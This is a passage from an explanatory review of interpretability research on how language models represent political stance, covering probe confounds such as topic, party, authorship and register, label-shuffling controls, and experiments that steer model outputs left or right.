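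Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got further by labelling features with Stack Exchange posts that people had already tagged. Their features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Surprisingly, screening features for an effect on the output added little, because those with carefully checked labels often affected it anyway. This suggests that poor labels explain part of the earlier failure. However, the tags are topics such as "baseball", and a feature for a political stance has to change what the text argues, not just bring up a subject.

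### Middle layers or top layers?

Probes first predict party and ideology well in the middle layers, while Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found most of their political neurons in the top layers. These results conflict less than they seem to. The tweet probe's performance levelled off in the middle layers and held through the last one, so the top layers carry the information too. And the neuron score measures where fine-tuning made the largest difference, which may not be where political information first appears.

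The top layers would probably also score high whatever the training was about. A change in layer 5 alters the input to all 27 layers above it, so differences between the left and right copies can build up from layer to layer. The score also doesn't account for the usual size of a neuron's activations, which are often larger in later layers. Comparing each difference with the neuron's normal variation would remove part of this effect.

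The rest may reflect a division of labour between layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used model weights instead of example texts to study features in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Tam found the partisan direction. Features that recognise particular input words were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that promote particular output words were rare in the early layers and made up more than half of the total in the last layer. In the middle layers, features had their greatest influence on the next layer's attention. Arad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Gemma 2, where features a little past the halfway point scored low on both of their measures. Tam worked at about that depth, in layer 18 of 32.

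On this account, the middle layers identify what kind of political text the model is processing, and the top layers turn that into words. Fine-tuning a model to give right-leaning answers teaches it to choose different words, so the effects should be most visible in the top layers. Nobody has yet tested this whole account on political text. A test could patch only the middle-layer neurons from a right-leaning copy into the original model. If the top-layer neurons then changed as they do in the right-leaning copy, and the answers moved to the right, the top-layer neurons would be expressing a stance already determined in the middle layers.

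## Is a probe reading the stance, or something that travels with it?

In every method so far, researchers label texts or speakers as left or right, then look for whatever in the model matches the labels. But the two sides also differ in their subjects, their style, and who speaks for them. A probe can match the labels by using any of these differences, and its accuracy alone won't show whether it used one of them instead of stance. Relying on any of them would cause mistakes that a probe reading stance wouldn't make, so researchers can test for each one.

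### Topic

Suppose a researcher collects 100 statements from sources in which conservatives write mostly about immigration and progressives write mostly about climate change.

| | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 45 | 5 |
| Climate | 5 | 45 |

A rule that calls every immigration statement right-leaning and every climate statement left-leaning gets 90 of the 100 correct without using stance. On a balanced set, with 25 statements for each combination of topic and stance, the same rule gets 50 correct. New statements from the original sources would not expose the problem, because they would have the same mix of topics and the rule would again score about 90 percent.

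Vectors show how a direction picks up the topic. Suppose the activation for a statement is a sum of parts:

$$h = c + t\,a + s\,b + \text{noise}$$

Here $c$ is common to all statements, $t$ is 1 for immigration and -1 for climate, and $s$ is 1 for right-leaning and -1 for left-leaning. The vector $a$ is the effect of topic and $b$ is the effect of stance. Among the right-leaning statements, $t$ averages $(45-5)/50 = 0.8$. Among the left-leaning ones it averages -0.8. The difference between the two sides' average activations is therefore

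$$\mu_R - \mu_L = 1.6\,a + 2\,b$$

Topic usually changes the activations more than stance does. If $a$ has length 3, $b$ has length 1 and the two are at right angles, a statement's score along this direction is $14.4\,t + 2\,s$, measured from the midpoint between the two averages and ignoring noise. A left-leaning statement about immigration scores 12.4 and a right-leaning one about climate scores -12.4. Both fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, so the direction sorts the statements purely by topic.

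A trained probe can partly correct for topic, which varies within each side, just as Tam's probe corrected for other differences between tweets. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the same explanation for why a difference of averages can separate two classes poorly. The correction helps more when the stance signal is clearer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the textbook formula for the best linear direction misclassifies more than half of the exceptions (left-leaning immigration statements and right-leaning climate ones). With half that noise, it classifies most of them correctly.

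Contrastive pairs solve this problem at the source. If every topic has a right-leaning and a left-leaning statement, the difference within a pair is

$$(c + t\,a + b) - (c + t\,a - b) = 2\,b$$

and the topic cancels. Hu and colleagues built their data this way. But a pair cancels only what its two statements share. In one pair that they print, the left-leaning statement begins "The wealthy should be taxed at higher rates", while the right-leaning one ends "We should not burden the wealthy with unfairly high taxes". One calls for government action and the other objects to it. If most pairs followed this pattern, a probe could get them right by separating proposals from objections. Issues on which the right wants the government to act, such as building a border wall, would show whether it had done so.

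Pairs also don't guarantee that $b$ is the same for every topic. Each topic $k$ may have its own vector $b_k$. A probe trained on topic 1 alone will learn something close to $b_1$, and its success on topic 2 depends on $b_1 \cdot b_2$. If the two vectors are at right angles, the probe will do no better than guessing. It could even get the new topic backwards. This could happen if the model represents how much government action each statement supports. On immigration, the right-leaning side usually wants more enforcement, so the probe would learn that more government means right. On climate, the left-leaning side wants more regulation, so the probe would label that side right-leaning.

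A held-out-topic test helps check whether the probe is reading the stance or something correlated with it. The researcher trains the probe on all topics but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each topic. It helps to report the AUC within the held-out topic as well as the accuracy, because a new topic can shift all the scores past the probe's cut-off without changing their order.

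Hu and colleagues describe tests on held-out statements from their own dataset and on statements from other sources, but not on a topic left out of training. Their data would allow such a test. For example, the civil dimension covers civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion and free speech, so they could train on four of these and test on the fifth. They also have about ten statements for every headline, so a random split would put statements about the same headline in both the training and test sets. The headline alone doesn't reveal the side, because both sides respond to it, but GPT-4o may have used the same phrases each time it argued one side.

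### Enough dimensions to fit anything

A probe can also succeed without relying on topic, stance or any other real property. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied how nine open models handle subjects that the Chinese government censors. The main set had 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100 percent accuracy at every layer examined in all nine models.

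Frank then trained the same kind of classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations to separate prompts about food from prompts about technology, with eight prompts on each topic. It also reached 100 percent at every layer examined, as did classifiers for science versus history and geography versus music. Frank also shuffled the labels on the 48 political prompts at random 200 times, and accuracy was still 100 percent from the third layer onward.

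The explanation is simple algebra. To fit the labels $y_j$ exactly, the classifier needs weights $w$ that satisfy

$$w \cdot h_j = y_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 48$$

In Qwen3-8B, $w$ contains 4,096 numbers, so the 48 equations have 4,096 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any set of labels, including random ones. Frank's classifier had a small penalty on large weights, but it still got every label right.

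All of these scores were measured on the prompts used in training. When Frank tested on prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50 percent accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 73 and 100 percent in eight models. Frank also left out whole categories, for example testing on Tiananmen after training on the other five. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent.

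Choosing the best layer afterwards inflated the scores of two models. GLM-4 scored 94.8 percent at its best layer but averaged 78.8 percent over a band of middle and later layers that Frank had fixed in advance. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 99.0 and 83.3 percent. The test groups were also small. Qwen3-8B scored 88 percent on Xinjiang, its weakest category, and one mistake in eight prompts would produce that score.

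Frank's label is political sensitivity, not stance, so a neutral question about what happened in Tiananmen Square would have the same label as a defence of the government's actions there. The results on held-out categories show that the models represent something common to several censored subjects, which is closer to a very broad topic than to a position on a topic. A comparable test for stance would hold out a topic and check whether the probe can separate the two sides of it.

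The paper proposes four levels of evidence for a claim that a model represents a concept:

1. A probe separates the examples it trained on.
2. A probe classifies a category that was absent from its training.
3. Ablating the probe's direction changes what the model does.
4. The way the model fails after ablation reveals what else the direction carried.

The fourth level matters because a direction can encode more than its label suggests. When Frank ablated the political-sensitivity direction in Qwen3-8B, the model sometimes replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, so the direction probably also encoded facts about the event.

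The main political probes fall between the first and second levels. Kim and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Tam all tested their probes on unseen examples, which rules out a probe that only memorised its labels. The probes could still be detecting a topic or style that the training and test examples share. Kim and colleagues went further by applying their probe to news outlets, although the outlet prompts named no political issue.

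A probe can clearly beat shuffled labels even when the direction it finds has no detectable effect on the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions associated with models abandoning their answers. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, well above a control that shuffled labels within each question, but ablating it had no effect. Ablating another, with a score of 0.778, reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

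Small samples can also give the wrong direction. When Frank used eight pairs of prompts to find a safety direction in Yi-1.5-9B, its cosine similarity to the political direction was 0.83. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs before comparing directions, which Hu and colleagues' dataset easily meets.

### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the worry that probes can be too flexible. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

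| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so we can learn little about ELMo from its small advantage. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

With political data, a probe can have high selectivity without having learned stance. In the immigration and climate example, a probe that learned only the topic would score 90 percent on new statements with the real labels. If the researcher shuffled the labels across all 100 statements and retrained it, it would score about 50 percent, so its selectivity would be about 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target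 property, which is too strong a conclusion for political data.

Shuffling labels only among examples that share a feature tests whether a probe relies on that feature alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Because a probe might succeed by detecting the position, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

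A control for political probes would shuffle stance labels within each topic. Of the 50 immigration statements, 45 would still be labeled "right", but those 45 would be chosen at random. A topic-only probe would score 90 percent on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be zero. Any advantage on the real labels would have to come from something that varies within a topic.

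### Party

Kim and colleagues' probe could not rely on topic, since each prompt contained only a politician's name. Its easiest shortcut is party. If two parties were equal in size and their DW-NOMINATE scores did not overlap, a probe that separated the parties but ordered lawmakers at random within each would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with those scores. Using the party label alone would give an even higher correlation.

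To see why, rank all the lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. A label that says only "Democrat" or "Republican" leaves everyone in a party tied, and Spearman's method gives tied people their average rank. Every Democrat therefore gets 0.25 and every Republican gets 0.75. The true ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12. The label's ranks are each 0.25 away from the middle, so their variance is 1/16. Because each label rank is the average of the true ranks in that party, the correlation is the square root of the ratio between the variances:

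$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1/16}{1/12}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$$

The parties don't need to be exactly equal in size. If one party has a share $p$ of the lawmakers, the result is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, which is still 0.85 for a 60–40 split.

Someone who knew only each lawmaker's party could therefore slightly outperform the best single head in each of the three models (0.861 at most) and roughly match the average of the 32 best heads.

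The share of variance explained has the same weakness. Suppose the party averages are 0.9 apart on the DW-NOMINATE scale and members have a standard deviation of 0.15 around their own party's average, which is roughly right for recent Congresses. Party alone then explains

$$\frac{0.45^2}{0.45^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.90$$

of the variance. The best heads in Kim and colleagues' study explained 0.82 to 0.83.

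This doesn't mean that the probes detected only party. Their predictions were continuous, so they could not benefit from ties as a party label does, and their fair baseline is the lower figure of 0.75. But party accounts for most of the overall correlation, which makes it weak evidence that the probes detected differences within parties. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party. Their plot names moderates such as Joe Manchin and Susan Collins, but a few familiar examples cannot replace a test on everyone.

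The missing figures would be easy to compute from the existing predictions. A researcher could also retrain the probe after shuffling the DW-NOMINATE scores separately within each party. Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among all lawmakers, which removed both the differences between parties and the order within them. Shuffling within parties would remove only the order, so the drop in correlation would measure how well the probe predicts the scores beyond what party alone explains.

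A harder test would be to train the probe on one party and test it on the other. If the direction represents how conservative someone is, and not just which party they belong to, a probe trained only on differences among Democrats, such as those between Manchin and Elizabeth Warren, should place Collins to the left of Rand Paul. Success would be much better evidence of a left–right scale than another high correlation across both parties.

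### Authors

Each lawmaker appears only once in Kim and colleagues' data, but Tam's 190,491 tweets come from far fewer people. Congress has 535 voting members, so even with turnover between 2016 and 2023, the average member in the dataset probably posted more than 200 of them. Tam tested the probe with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. If the folds were random, a member with 200 tweets would have about 160 in the training data and 40 in the test data.

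A probe could then identify the party by recognising the author. Suppose author $k$'s habits shift the activations by a vector $g_k$. There are fewer authors than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations, so unless some of these vectors are combinations of others, there are weights $w$ for which

$$w \cdot g_k = 1 \text{ for every Republican}, \qquad w \cdot g_k = -1 \text{ for every Democrat}$$

This works even if the Republicans' habits have nothing in common. The situation is the same as with Frank's 48 equations, with authors in place of prompts, except that the solution also works on new tweets by the same people.

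A tweet in Tam's paper shows how this could happen. Senator Rand Paul posts "Happy Festivus" every December, and Tam mentions the greeting as a tweet with no partisan signal. A person who didn't know about the habit couldn't guess the party from the text, but a probe trained on the greeting from other years could confidently label it Republican.

Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets in one fold. The dataset includes the account name for every tweet, so this would be a simple change. With it, the AUC of 0.935 would probably fall without collapsing, because members of the same party share slogans and favourite subjects. Hewitt and Liang's method could directly measure how much the probe gains from recognising authors. A researcher would give each member a random party, train a probe on some of each member's tweets and test it on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the probe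 gains little. A much higher one would mean that part of the original result may have come from members' habits.

Separating the authors does not control for which party holds power. The opposition attacks the president more often than the president's own party does. A probe trained only on tweets from Joe Biden's presidency could learn that attacks on the administration are Republican. It would then mislabel many tweets from Donald Trump's first term. Tam's data cover both presidencies, which should weaken this shortcut, but the paper does not report the probe's performance for each one. Training on one presidency and testing on the other would show whether the probe detects party or opposition to the president.

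Hu and colleagues avoided differences between writers by having GPT-4o write all the text. Their probe may instead have learned GPT-4o's stereotypes of how each side talks. Testing the probe on statements by many people whose positions on each issue are known would show how much of its accuracy depends on those stereotypes.

### Register and the 0.169 offset

Register is the hardest of these signals to notice, because it can appear in texts that have no political content. It probably explains the offset in *The Neutral Mask*, where 84 unfinished sentences averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct completed them with balanced text. Tam used a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets to find out where the offset came from.

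Multiplying each part of the rebuilt activation by the probe's direction $w$ splits the score into contributions from the autoencoder's constant vector $b$, its active features (with strengths $z_i$ and directions $d_i$) and the error it leaves:

$$h \cdot w = b \cdot w + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + \text{error}$$

| Part | Average contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, $b \cdot w$ | 0.114 | 68% |
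| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for every sentence, whether about abortion or steak, so it cannot reflect the model's view of anything. Tam interprets it as the position of the average congressional tweet on the partisan axis.

That interpretation doesn't fit the tweet scores in the same paper. Democratic tweets average -0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so any mixture of the two must average between those figures, and 0.114 is outside that range. The likely reason is that an autoencoder's features can only have zero or positive strength, so their contributions need not average to zero. The constant has to make up the difference, so it is not simply the average of the training data. If the two parties posted about equally often, the average tweet scores close to zero, so its features and error must contribute about -0.117.

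The 68 percent can't explain why the sentences score higher than the tweets, because the constant is also part of every tweet's score and cancels when we compare the two. The sentences score higher because their features and error add about 0.055, while those of the average tweet subtract 0.117. A different autoencoder might also have a different constant, and so give a different percentage for the same activations. Tam's broader conclusion still holds, since none of the five features with recognisable policy content was active in the Instruct model. But the offset must come from how the activations for these sentences differ from those for tweets.

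One feature gives a clue about that difference. About 34 active features pushed a typical sentence towards the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 pushed it the other way, by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributed 79.4 percent of the small net push towards the Republican side, and was the largest contributor for 83 of the 84 sentences, all but the one about steak. Of the 20 tweets that activated it most strongly, 18 came from Republicans and two from Democrats. They covered subjects as different as Hamas, fentanyl and election reform, but shared a format of numbered points, lettered sub-points, statistics and citations.

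An instruct model tends to answer in this structured style. If Republicans used it more often in the tweets, the probe would score even a balanced answer in that style as slightly Republican. Tam calls the result a "geometric shadow" of the style the model learned in training.

The explanation is plausible, but the 79.4 percent figure overstates the feature's importance. Most of the other contributions cancel out, so a modest one can account for nearly all of the remainder. Feature 32143 adds about 0.033, which is 14 percent of the total push towards the Republican side and about a fifth of the 0.169. Also, twenty tweets are too few to show how the two parties generally use the format.

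A researcher could test whether the probe responds to register by rewriting tweets without changing their arguments. For example, they could turn a Democratic tweet into a numbered list with citations, and a formal Republican tweet into a casual one. If the scores moved towards the other party, that would show the probe was responding to register.

Another approach is to remove the format statistically. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends predicting the activations from features of the format, subtracting the predictions, and training a new probe on what remains. For tweets, the features might include length, lists, links and capital letters. The paper warns that this can remove signal along with the format. If a party uses formal lists more often when it argues for certain policies, subtracting the format also removes part of the political difference.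 Rewriting the texts avoids this problem because the researcher can change the format without changing the argument.

### A design that separates the signals

An experiment outside politics shows how to combine these tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions are often multiple-choice, so a probe might detect only the layout.

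Devbunova varied the two properties independently, writing both test questions and user requests in benchmark and casual formats. The standard probe, trained on benchmark questions and casual requests in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified 94.5 percent of the user requests in benchmark format as tests, but none of the casual test questions. A probe trained on all four combinations misclassified only 7.2 percent of those requests and correctly classified every casual test question. Making user requests sound more academic without changing their layout had almost no effect. This suggests that probes may be more sensitive to rigid formats than to tone, as feature 32143 appears to be.

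Even the improved probe might have learned to recognise the datasets. The casual test questions came from one dataset and the casual requests from another, and the final test drew on the same sources as the training. A political version should therefore test the probe on sources not used in training, as well as include every combination of the properties.

Such a study could use 20 topics. On half of them, the left would want the government to act, as with a carbon tax, and on the other half the right would, as with a border wall. People would write statements on both sides of each topic, in both formal and combative registers, and attribute each one to a Democrat or a Republican, making eight combinations per topic. With 25 statements for each combination, the dataset would have 4,000 statements. Every writer would argue for both sides equally often, so recognising the writer would not reveal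 the stance.

This set could first test the existing probes. The most useful statements are those on which a rival explanation and the stance disagree.

| If a probe tracks only... | Statements that would expose it | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Both sides of the same topic | About 50% |
| Support for government action | The right calling for a border wall, the left opposing it | Near 0% if it treats action as left-leaning |
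| The speaker's party | A Republican arguing for a carbon tax, a Democrat arguing against it | Near 0% |
| The author | Both sides argued by the same writer | About 50% |
| Register | Each side written in the other's usual style | Near 0% |

A stance probe should score well in every row. Results between these extremes would show which shortcuts a probe relies on and how heavily. The accuracies assume a suitable cut-off.

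The researchers could then train a new probe on the balanced data. For each test, they would leave out one topic and one group of writers, and choose the layer using only the training data. With 200 statements on the held-out topic, the standard error of the accuracy would be up to about 3.5 percentage points if the statements were independent, and somewhat more because statements by the same writer resemble one another. Averaging over all 20 topics would make the estimate more precise. As baselines, the researchers would use a probe retrained with the labels shuffled within each combination of topic, register and speaker's party, and a word-count classifier.

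A probe that passed would still detect only an attributed stance. To look for the model's own leaning, the researchers would have to compare the probe's readings on neutral questions with the model's answers.

Most of this would not rule out one other explanation, which is that the probe tracks whether a Democrat would endorse a statement, whoever the speaker is. That could look like tracking ideology because most Democrats hold the left-leaning position on nearly every American issue. Only issues where party and ideology diverge can distinguish the two explanations. Tariffs are a good candidate, because free trade is traditionally a pro-market position, but Republicans under Trump have generally supported tariffs. A probe for market economics should place a defence of free trade on the right, while a probe for typical party positions should place it on the left.

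## Does changing the internal signal change what the model says?

A model may make no use of what a probe reads, even if the probe passes all of these tests and reads stance from the activations almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues found a likely case in Llama-2-7b-chat. One of its ten best heads for predicting lawmakers' scores is in layer 26, where the probe reached a correlation of 0.84. But when the researchers pushed the predictive heads in layers 22 and above to the left or right, the slant of the model's writing did not follow (the correlation between the two was -0.022). Pushing predictive heads in earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.540. The late pushes may have failed partly because few layers were left to act on them, but a high probe score did not guarantee an effect on the writing.

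### Why a readable signal may go unused

A small change $\Delta h$ to an activation alters the model's preference for "agree" over "disagree" by approximately

$$\Delta \log \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} \approx g \cdot \Delta h$$

where $g$ lists how sensitive the answer is to each number in the activation. The layers that come afterwards determine $g$. A probe's weights $w$ depend on the activations and their labels, and training never takes $g$ into account. If $w$ and $g$ are at right angles, the probe can be very accurate even though a small push along $w$ leaves the answer unchanged.

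This can happen because models compute more than a particular answer requires. Given the words "Joe Manchin represented the state of", a model probably retrieves his party along with other facts about him, but only the state helps it predict the next word.

Steering and ablation test whether a model's output depends on a direction $u$ of length one. Steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha u$, and ablation replaces it with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. For a text that scores 0.2 along $u$, steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ changes the score to -0.3, and ablation changes it to 0. If steering changes the answer, moving the activation along $u$ is sufficient to influence the output, at least at that value of $\alpha$. If ablation changes the answer, the original answer depended on something stored along $u$.

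### Essays that follow the push

Kim and colleagues steered the outputs of individual attention heads, using the weights of the probes they had trained on politicians' names. They replaced each chosen head's output $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is that head's probe weights and $\sigma$ estimates how much its activations normally vary. They did this at every token the model wrote, in the 16 to 96 most predictive heads at once, with $\alpha$ between -30 (liberal) and 30 (conservative). The size of the push also depends on the length of $\theta$, so $\alpha = 20$ does not mean 20 standard deviations, and values of $\alpha$ from different papers aren't comparable.

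Three models wrote essays beginning "Regarding [issue], I believe that" on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. Each model wrote one essay for every combination of issue, strength of the change and number of attention heads changed, for a total of 1,134 across the three models. GPT-4o rated their slant on a seven-point scale. As a check, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of the Llama essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

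When the researchers steered 64 or more attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the output was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that strength accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in slant ratings for Llama and about 15 percent for the other two. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between issues, so the effect may be more consistent within a single issue. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, possibly because people hold a wider range of positions on them than on free speech or trust in science.

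The push can add a position without removing the opposite one. On same-sex marriage, Llama with $\alpha = 20$ first wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

Steering can also change the reasons the model gives for a position without changing the position. The researchers gave Llama neutral facts about two events from after its training data ended, a US law promoting nuclear power and the 2023 car workers' strike, and had it write 21 essays on each. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470. When steered right, the model called the strike unnecessary. But it supported the nuclear law in both cases, emphasising the climate and marginalised communities when steered left, and independence from Russia and China when steered right. A rating of overall slant counts changes in both positions and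 reasons.

Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 percent of the responses were coherent. At -50, Mistral's essay on abortion turned into "are not able to work" repeated over and over.

### From a mild shift to broken sentences

Hu and colleagues show that the useful range can be narrow. They asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth while pushing its activations in layers 15 to 25 along a direction found with representation engineering (RepE).

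| Push | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Gives arguments on both sides |
| Left, 1.5 | Challenges the idea that inheritance is legitimate |
| Right, 1.5 | Supports inheritance, but adds that everyone should have access to financial resources |
| Right, 2 | Calls inheritance a "fantastic way" to pass on assets |
| Right, 2.5 | Repeats words such as "believe", "support" and "agree" without forming sentences |

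The word choice in the last answer suggests that the direction might partly represent agreement. Agreeing is also the right-leaning answer to this question, so pushing the model towards agreement could have produced the same sequence of answers.

Their other example counts against this explanation. They asked the model whether the social impact of the statement "taxes should be increased on the rich to provide for the poor" was positive or negative. A right-leaning push made "negative" a more likely next word, whereas a push towards agreement should have favoured "positive". However, the two examples may have used different directions. A better test would use many questions and make "no" the right-leaning answer to half of them.

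The tax example also shows later layers overriding an earlier signal. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-matching step to earlier layers to see which words those layers favour. In the right-steered model, "subject" replaced "negative" in the last two layers, which they suggest could begin a reply such as "This is a subjective question". They conclude that a model's output does not always reflect its internal state. But they had added the right-leaning signal themselves, so the example doesn't show that the unsteered model had a hidden right-leaning opinion.

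A separate test on Llama3-8B shifted the activations in one layer at a time. Shifting the middle layers worked best, which roughly agrees with the results from individual heads. In very early or very late layers, the shift either distorted the activations too much or barely moved them.

### Reversed positions and invented quotations

Tam used the direction learned from congressional tweets to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 150 prompts about contested issues. Most of the prompts appear to be unfinished sentences. Tam pushed the activations along this direction at layer 18, where the partisan signal was already stable and 14 layers remained to act on it. Each push was 15 to 30 percent of the activation vector's length.

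On some prompts, the model's position reversed. It completed "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer way to provide healthcare when Tam pushed the signal left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam pushed it right. Sometimes only the register or the sources changed. The model argued against repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed, but it quoted a Democratic senator when pushed left and cited medical associations when pushed right.

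The model also invented quotations from real politicians. Even the weakest push produced a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, with a specific estimate of a tax increase. Tam could not trace such statements to anything the named politicians had said, though the politicians' general political alignment usually matched the direction of the push.

It is less clear that steering caused the inventions. Ablating the direction also produced a made-up newspaper byline, with a date and time. The model may have been continuing the prompts as news articles, which contain names and quotations, while steering influenced whose name appeared. Tam's tables show the ablated and steered texts but not the model's output without intervention, so readers can't tell how often it would have invented a source anyway.

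Tam calls the changes "systematic and predictable", but prints examples for only ten of the 150 prompts and gives no count for the full set. One of the ten appears to go the wrong way. Enlarging the Supreme Court has mostly been a Democratic proposal, yet the leftward push produced a statement against it, attributed to Barack Obama. The rightward push produced text calling it "a power grab by Trump", followed by an explanation of why a larger court would be constitutional. If people rated the outputs for all 150 prompts without knowing the direction of the push, their ratings would show how typical this is.

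Steering also affected answers on subjects without an obvious political position. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Recommendations for cars and home energy hardly changed. The city recommendations suggest that the direction carries cultural associations with each party as well as the party's policy positions.

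### Judging, voting and rewriting

In a 2025 paper, Zhang applied the method for steering attention heads to three tasks other than essay writing. In the first, the steered models judged whether each of 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. The table shows the correlation between the steering strength and the average judgement.

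| Model | 8 heads pushed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | -0.98 | -0.99 | -0.97 | -0.72 | -0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | -0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | -0.67 | 0.35 | -0.99 | -0.91 | -0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative figure means that pushing a model left made it call more statements conservative. The printed scoring (2 for liberal, -2 for conservative) would make the figure for this pattern positive, so the calculation probably used the reverse scoring. With 32 heads, Llama 2 called most statements conservative at -30 and most liberal at 30.

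Each correlation comes from only seven averages, one for each strength. It measures how steadily the average changed, not by how much, so -0.99 here doesn't mean a larger effect than 0.607 in the essay experiment. With seven independent points, a correlation larger than roughly 0.75 in size is unlikely to occur by chance. Ten of the fifteen correlations are that large, and within each model these have the same sign. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to respond in the opposite way from the other two models.

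Pushing Llama 2 and Qwen left makes them rate other texts as further right, which Zhang compares to confirmation bias. Zhang suggests that in Llama 3.1, ideology and the perception of bias share one dimension. A simpler possible explanation is that pushing a model left makes it more likely to produce the word "liberal", whatever the question. Having the model answer "A" or "B" instead, and swapping what the letters mean halfway through, would help separate these explanations.

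Voting was harder to steer. The models answered 40 prompts asking them to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, either "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, but steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often. The paper describes Qwen as largely resistant to steering, while Zhang's 2026 thesis reports a weak and inconsistent shift to the right.

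The thesis discusses several possible explanations. Votes may depend on what the model associates with each candidate, the persona may determine the answer too strongly for the intervention to change it, or training as an assistant may favour responses that happen to sound liberal. A ceiling could also hide an effect. Suppose the persona gives Biden log-odds of 6, a probability of 99.8 percent. An intervention that lowers the log-odds by 3 still leaves a probability of 95 percent, and the recorded vote does not change. Reporting the probabilities would reveal such shifts, and removing the persona would test whether it prevented the votes from changing.

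In the rewriting task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements to be neutral, and GPT-5 rated the results. Without steering, the model did this fairly well. With steering set to -30, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights, and the ratings moved left. At 30, the ratings moved right, but the printed example became incoherent.

Zhang attributes the differences between left and right to the models' original training and their later training as assistants. Leftward pushes had less effect than rightward ones on judgements of bias but produced more fluent rewriting, so the differences don't all favour one side. The same value of $\alpha$ may also move a model further outside its normal range in one direction than in the other.

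The thesis extends the method to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images. With $\alpha = -100$, the model drew Hillary Clinton in a Zhongshan suit, the high-collared style associated with Mao, and with $\alpha = 100$ it drew her in a heavy black leather jacket. Neither outfit looks much like what an American liberal or conservative would wear. Although the direction was learned from votes in Congress, it apparently produced a picture of left and right that did not come from those votes.

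### Steering emotions instead of politics

Directions for nonpolitical concepts can also change political answers. Researchers first reported emotion vectors, which are directions for emotion concepts, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found a similar arrangement of positive and negative emotions in two open models.

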